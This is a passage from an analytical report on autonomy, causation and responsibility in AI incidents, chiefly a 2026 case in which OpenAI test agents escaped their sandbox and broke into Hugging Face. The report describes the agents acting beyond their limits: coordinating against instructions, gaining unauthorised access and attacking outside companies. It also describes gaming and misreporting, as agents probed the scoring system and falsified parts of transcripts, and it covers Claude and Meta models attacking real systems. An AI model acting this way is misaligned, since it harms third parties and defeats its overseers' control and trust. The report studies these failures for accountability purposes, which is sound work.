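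Compulsory reporting would help only partly. As The Next Web points out, a company can report only what it knows about. Representative Nathaniel Moran's draft *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give developers of the most capable models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about behaviour such as evading oversight or gaining unauthorised access. But it would exempt the reports from public disclosure, so the department might know of earlier cases of a harm that a company had called the first of its kind, while the public still believed the company.

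METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would be able to search training data for similar behaviour. Their findings could move some dates back even further, since a model may have done the same thing many times in training before doing it to a real company.

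### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program onto the internet from a computer at MIT. The program, now known as the Morris worm, broke into a computer, searched it for the addresses of other computers, and tried to copy itself to them. It had four ways of getting in, including guessing passwords and exploiting a flaw in a mail program. Morris could not direct it once it was running.

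Morris had tried to keep the worm from overloading the machines it reached. Before copying itself, it checked whether the computer already had a copy. Morris expected people to defend their computers by making them falsely report that they did, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often each computer would be checked. Copies piled up, and perhaps 6,000 machines, or a tenth of the internet, slowed down or crashed, though that figure was always a rough guess. With a friend's help, he sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late.

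A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he argued that the government should have had to prove that he intended to cause damage. The court held that the government had to prove only that he intended to access the computers without authorisation. The judges did not discuss whether the worm, rather than Morris, had accessed them.

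If "autonomous" means running without human direction, the worm was autonomous and is a precedent for every AI agent that has broken into a computer since. It found its own targets and did far more harm than its author wanted. By the same definition, an earlier program was autonomous too. In 1982 John Shoch and Jon Hupp, researchers at Xerox, described an experimental program they had left running overnight on their office network. In the morning they found about a hundred crashed machines.

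If a system is autonomous only when it chooses means that nobody wrote for it, neither program is autonomous. Morris wrote all four of the worm's methods of breaking in, and the worm could not have created a fifth. This difference also limits what we can learn about AI agents from his conviction, since he meant the worm to enter other people's computers.

The 1988 worm was new mostly in its scale. There was also a policy vacuum of the kind Moor had described three years earlier, because administrators across the country were fighting the same program with nobody to coordinate them. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency set up an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University to do this.

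### The drone in Libya

In 2021, headlines around the world announced that a drone had hunted down and perhaps killed people in Libya without a human ordering it to. The drone was the Kargu-2, a small Turkish aircraft that carries explosives and crashes into its target. The headlines were based on a report by a United Nations panel of experts on fighting in 2020. The report said that retreating forces were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that these weapons could attack without a data connection to their operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

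That passage does not establish that an autonomous killing took place. It describes what the Kargu-2 could do, but not whether anyone had used it that way or whether it killed anyone. The word "remotely" suggests that people may have been controlling some of the weapons. The head of STM, which makes the drone, said afterwards that it could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but nobody has published evidence from Libya that would settle the matter.

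Even if a Kargu-2 did find and kill a soldier by itself, whether it was the first weapon to kill autonomously depends on what counts as autonomous. In 1943 both Germany and the United States began using torpedoes that steered towards the sound of a ship's propellers, with nobody guiding them after launch. If a weapon only has to work without human direction, these torpedoes came almost eighty years before the drone, and even a landmine might qualify. If it has to recognise a target from camera images, there is a much stronger case that the drone was first. Robert Sparrow's definition requires a weapon to have ends of its own, so under that definition the killing would not have been autonomous.

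### Loose and strict definitions

The table applies three definitions of autonomy to the same events. For the sake of argument, it treats the Kargu-2 as having attacked someone without an operator.

| Event | Ran without human direction | Chose means nobody had written for it | Had a goal nobody gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedoes, 1943 | Yes | No | No |
| Morris worm, 1988 | Yes | No | No |
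| Kargu-2, 2020 | Yes, by assumption | No | No |
| PocketOS deletion, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No evidence of one |
| Autonomous harms | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier cases like PocketOS | 3 | 0 | Does not apply |

Under the loosest definition, all four harms are autonomous, but only the torpedoes are new in that respect. Under the middle definition, only the PocketOS deletion is autonomous, and it has no precedent in the table, though it has some elsewhere, such as the Claude incident of January 2026. This pattern is general because every harm that meets a stricter definition also meets a looser one, so making the definition stricter can remove some of an incident's precedents but never add any. Under a stricter definition, fewer harms therefore count as autonomous, but those that still qualify are more likely to count as new.

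Neither definition is wrong, but a speaker has to use the same one throughout. A company might call its agent autonomous because nobody was directing it, and then call the accident unprecedented because no earlier program had chosen its own means. The first statement uses the loose definition, under which there are decades of precedents, including a program whose author was tried by a jury. The second uses the stricter one, so the company would have to show that its agent chose means nobody had given it. Engineers had been deleting the wrong database by mistake for years, so the company would also have to explain why a new way of choosing made the harm impossible to foresee.

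## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators know far more about these agents than about MJ Rathbun, because OpenAI kept many of the agents' messages to each other and the reasoning they wrote down before acting.

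### From a test to a break-in

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must attack a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, to prove that it succeeded. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection, and OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. It began launching tens of thousands of them on 7 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group.)

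On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same internal software server, and left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than fifty agents were exchanging messages. Agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that server. On 10 July one of them found leaked login credentials for Hugging Face, and the next day agents began running commands on the company's servers, eventually on 41 of them. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

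Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Hugging Face did not know whose system it was or which model it used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its test, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. The two companies compared their findings and realised they were probably investigating the same event. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the source and called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident".

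### What people decided

OpenAI chose the task, the models and the safeguards. To measure the most the models could do, it switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its public products. It had monitors that checked models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the current version of those monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

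Many of the tasks were probably impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898, or 22%, yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some of the training had also unintentionally rewarded cheating. In one case described in the technical report that OpenAI published in August, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing had increased during one of the training runs that produced the model.

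OpenAI also had warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led on-call staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. The staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company repaired the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling that response did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered.

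### What the agents decided

The instructions told each agent to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Nobody told the agents to contact one another, go online or attack another company. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

Most of the agents seem to have been looking for a way to fool the scoring system. They had already worked out how to calculate the flags, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. An AI classifier judged that, among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% were mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30% were mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI places more emphasis on the search for solutions. Its scorer did not check how an agent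 had found the flag, so the agents could have submitted what they had on the first night and received full marks.

Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was not part of the task, but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few refused to take part. One attacker asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, and another attacker vetoed the idea as manipulative. Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried.

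### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and took no fee. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to do the reading. These reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The reading agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments.

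OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark. One marked removal concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model. The agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate and how well OpenAI had investigated. The independent evidence is therefore much better on what the agents did than on what people at OpenAI did, for which readers have to rely mostly on OpenAI.

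### One agent or seven hundred

Each run of the model, with its tools and task, is a good candidate for an agent by any behavioural test. One run that coordinated much of the cheating pursued a possible connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs it had to attack. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to stop pursuing the idea. Kenton and colleagues look for this kind of change, in which a system stops doing something that no longer serves its goal.

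For a follower of Davidson, the written reasoning is also stronger evidence that the agents acted for reasons than the PocketOS agent's confession was. The agents wrote it before they acted, and it was part of the model's input when it produced the next step. A sceptic can still doubt that the words expressed a desire. Deborah Johnson would presumably describe the incident as something people at OpenAI did with software.

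There is also a case for treating the group as an agent. Its members divided up the work, assigned owners to projects and could ask one another to wait. One agent that was running out of its allotted computation passed its notes to a new agent with the same task. At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board took part. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a very long-lived single agent probably could not have.

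But the group often failed to act as a single agent. Its members ignored requests to pause and overwrote each other's work, and one gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. The group had nothing as settled as the voting procedure of List's company, and was more like a crowd of volunteers, some of whom are good at giving orders.

The choice of boundary affects the remedy. OpenAI should stop agents from communicating if the group was the problem, but it has to change the model if each run was. It probably needs to do both, because on 8 May, before the first message board, a single agent in training had tried and failed to reach the internet by attacking the same server.

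### Goals, means and supervision

KQED reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, found it "mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously". The agents did choose their means autonomously. They chose every step from the first message to the break-in, and in doing so violated an instruction that limited them to one flaw.

It is much less true of the goal. OpenAI wanted the agents to capture flags, and nearly everything they did was an attempt to get credit for capturing them. The figure of 47 supports this, because if the agents had wanted to attack companies, the agents with solvable tasks should have been on the board too.

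Some agents also seem to have acquired the aim of helping the others. Several risked or gave up their own chance of passing to run an experiment for the group. OpenAI thinks the habit of collaborating spread from training in which agents worked in teams, so this aim may have come from training rather than from the task. However, one of the agents that gave up its run reasoned that it already had almost no chance of passing. A better test would be whether an agent that was likely to pass would do the same.

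OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, and it had taken their server offline on 5 July. Nobody stopped them from 8 to 19 July because nobody knew what was happening. The test was designed to run without a user, so it would have been at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale even if nothing had gone wrong. The comparison with driving also works better here than it did for PocketOS, because OpenAI had built something like a car that needs no driver inside a fenced area, and it got out of that area.

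### Who caused the attack

The attack would not have happened if OpenAI had not run the test, or without the flaws in the server software and in Hugging Face's systems. It might also not have happened if users had not let their credentials leak. If any one of the 700 agents would have been enough to cause the break-in, each scores 1/700 on Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, while OpenAI scores 1. But the agents were not interchangeable. The one that found the credentials scores 1 if no other agent would have found them and less otherwise, and only rerunning the test could show whether another would have.

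The on-call staff's advice of 27 June is a weaker cause of the attack on Hugging Face than it first appears. The agents that carried out the attack did not start until 7 July or later, after OpenAI had wiped the old message board, so stopping the June run would not have been enough by itself to prevent it. Stopping the run might have helped if it had led someone to explain the message board to the people who later approved the restart. An even earlier response could have changed the model, since OpenAI trained it during the weeks when agents had a message board and unauthorised internet access.

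OpenAI might argue, following Hart and Honoré, that the agents' own choices broke the causal chain. That argument is stronger here than it was for the PocketOS agent, because many of these agents knew they were exceeding their task. But it is doubtful that they chose freely, because OpenAI had trained them never to give up and then given them tasks they could not do.

### Who was to blame

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The attorney general's position is more convincing. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run had used leaked credentials to create pages on Hugging Face, so anyone who had studied that day's records could have guessed that an attack might happen and that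 Hugging Face might be the target.

In OpenAI's defence, it ran the test to find out how dangerous its models were, it isolated them, and they escaped through flaws that nobody had known about. That would be a good excuse for a first escape, but by 7 July OpenAI knew that agents in this same test had taken over the server that was supposed to contain them. It fixed the holes they had used and gave a new set of agents the chance to look for others. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the summary it published on the same day, it wrote "should have", and only that wording is an admission of fault.

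If OpenAI was careless, there is no responsibility gap by Königs's standard. The argument from risk leads to the same conclusion, since a company that builds a sandbox knows what might get out. It is harder to say which people at OpenAI deserve the blame. One team had seen the message board in May and responders saw it again in June, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about it. The on-call staff could easily become a moral crumple zone because their advice is the easiest mistake in the record to quote, even though the people who decided to run the test without the monitors had more time to think than they did.

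These agents come closer to deserving blame than those in this report's earlier cases, because they wrote down moral judgments and occasionally acted on them. One paused because it had no authority to attack Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent posted the word "GO". People would blame a human who did that. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, however, count acting on moral reasons as part of moral control, and Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. The agents' refusals are the best evidence of moral control, but the same model also produced the attack.

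The main disagreements come from the definitions and not from the facts:

| Question | Yes, if | No, if |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agents act? | Acting means adjusting one's behaviour to a goal | It requires human-like intentions or a living body |
| Was the group an agent? | Shared aims and divided work are enough | A group needs a reliable way of making decisions |
| Was the attack autonomous? | No human chose or watched the steps | The agents had to set their own final goal |
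| Did OpenAI cause it? | A cause is anything without which it would not have happened | The agents' choices were free and informed enough to break the chain |
| Did it leave a responsibility gap? | Nobody could have foreseen or controlled it | Somebody was careless or knowingly took the risk |
| Do the agents deserve blame? | Making moral judgments and controlling one's acts is enough | Blame requires real understanding, commitments or the ability to suffer |

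### "The first known case"

OpenAI calls the incident the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". This is more careful than calling it unprecedented, mainly because "collective" excludes earlier break-ins by individual runs of Claude, which Anthropic had already disclosed when OpenAI published the claim on 26 August. The GTG-1002 spying campaign was earlier still, but its human operators had authorised it.

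| Respect | Was it new? | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Yes, hundreds of language-model agents working together | Single runs of Claude |
| Mechanism | Partly, the agents pooled discoveries but also used leaked credentials | Human hacking groups |
| Kind of harm | No, unauthorised access and copied data | Ordinary break-ins |
| Scale or speed | Partly, they went from one server to control over several groups of servers in under 13 hours | The Morris worm, which probably reached far more machines |
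| Principle | Probably not, anyone who runs a dangerous test must contain it | Laboratories that handle viruses |

OpenAI's report contains an earlier case that seems to fit its description of the attack on Hugging Face. From 26 June to 4 July, agents that were sharing commands and credentials on a message board took over OpenAI's internal server. They were acting collectively, offensively and without authorisation. OpenAI treats this takeover as preceding the incident. The attack on Hugging Face would then be the first known case only if an attack on the agents' own developer does not count, or if the June takeover was part of the same incident. Either reading is possible, but the second makes it harder to describe the July attack as unexpected.

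A new kind of actor carried out the break-in, but that does not excuse much. OpenAI itself writes that agent collectives "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and it recommends familiar precautions such as limiting each program's access and not relying on a single barrier. Criminal law is the area most likely to need a new principle, because no human intended the break-in.

### What Anthropic and Meta disclosed

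The Claude models had an excuse that OpenAI's agents lacked, because Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. In fact, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, had left the connection open. The models were looking for a hidden flag and had not been told where not to look, so they treated real companies as part of the exercise.

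The models reacted differently when signs appeared that the targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. In two of the runs, it did so because it decided the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' calendars showed the year as 2026. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

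Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to do what people intend. That is reasonable for a model that held a false belief Anthropic had given it, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after it no longer held that belief. The comparison with OpenAI also does not entirely favour Anthropic, since OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier, while Claude only had to use an open connection.

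Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had done something similar. In a statement quoted by CTV News, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said the model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark. Meta did not explain in the statement what the model had been told or whether it recognised that the target was real, so it is unclear whether the excuse for Claude's behaviour also applies here. Meta planned to publish a full retrospective, according to Rigsby's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test*.

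### Investigations and lawsuits

State officials have mostly ignored the question of whether the agents acted by themselves. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general announced that 15 states were demanding answers about OpenAI's lack of oversight (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama, one of the 15, issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The advocacy group that sued in September said that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

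The Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's system had hacked another company "on its own". In the lawsuit, California calls the same event "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the reporters meant that no human directed the system's steps and the state means that OpenAI is responsible for them.

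California alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance. It wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take any profits from its risky practices and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. Other labs' experience is some evidence that the problem is hard to avoid, but it also makes the problem easier to foresee.

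The most important new allegation in California's complaint, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), is that OpenAI officials told the state the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents. If that is correct, the dates matter, because only the incidents before July could have served as warnings.
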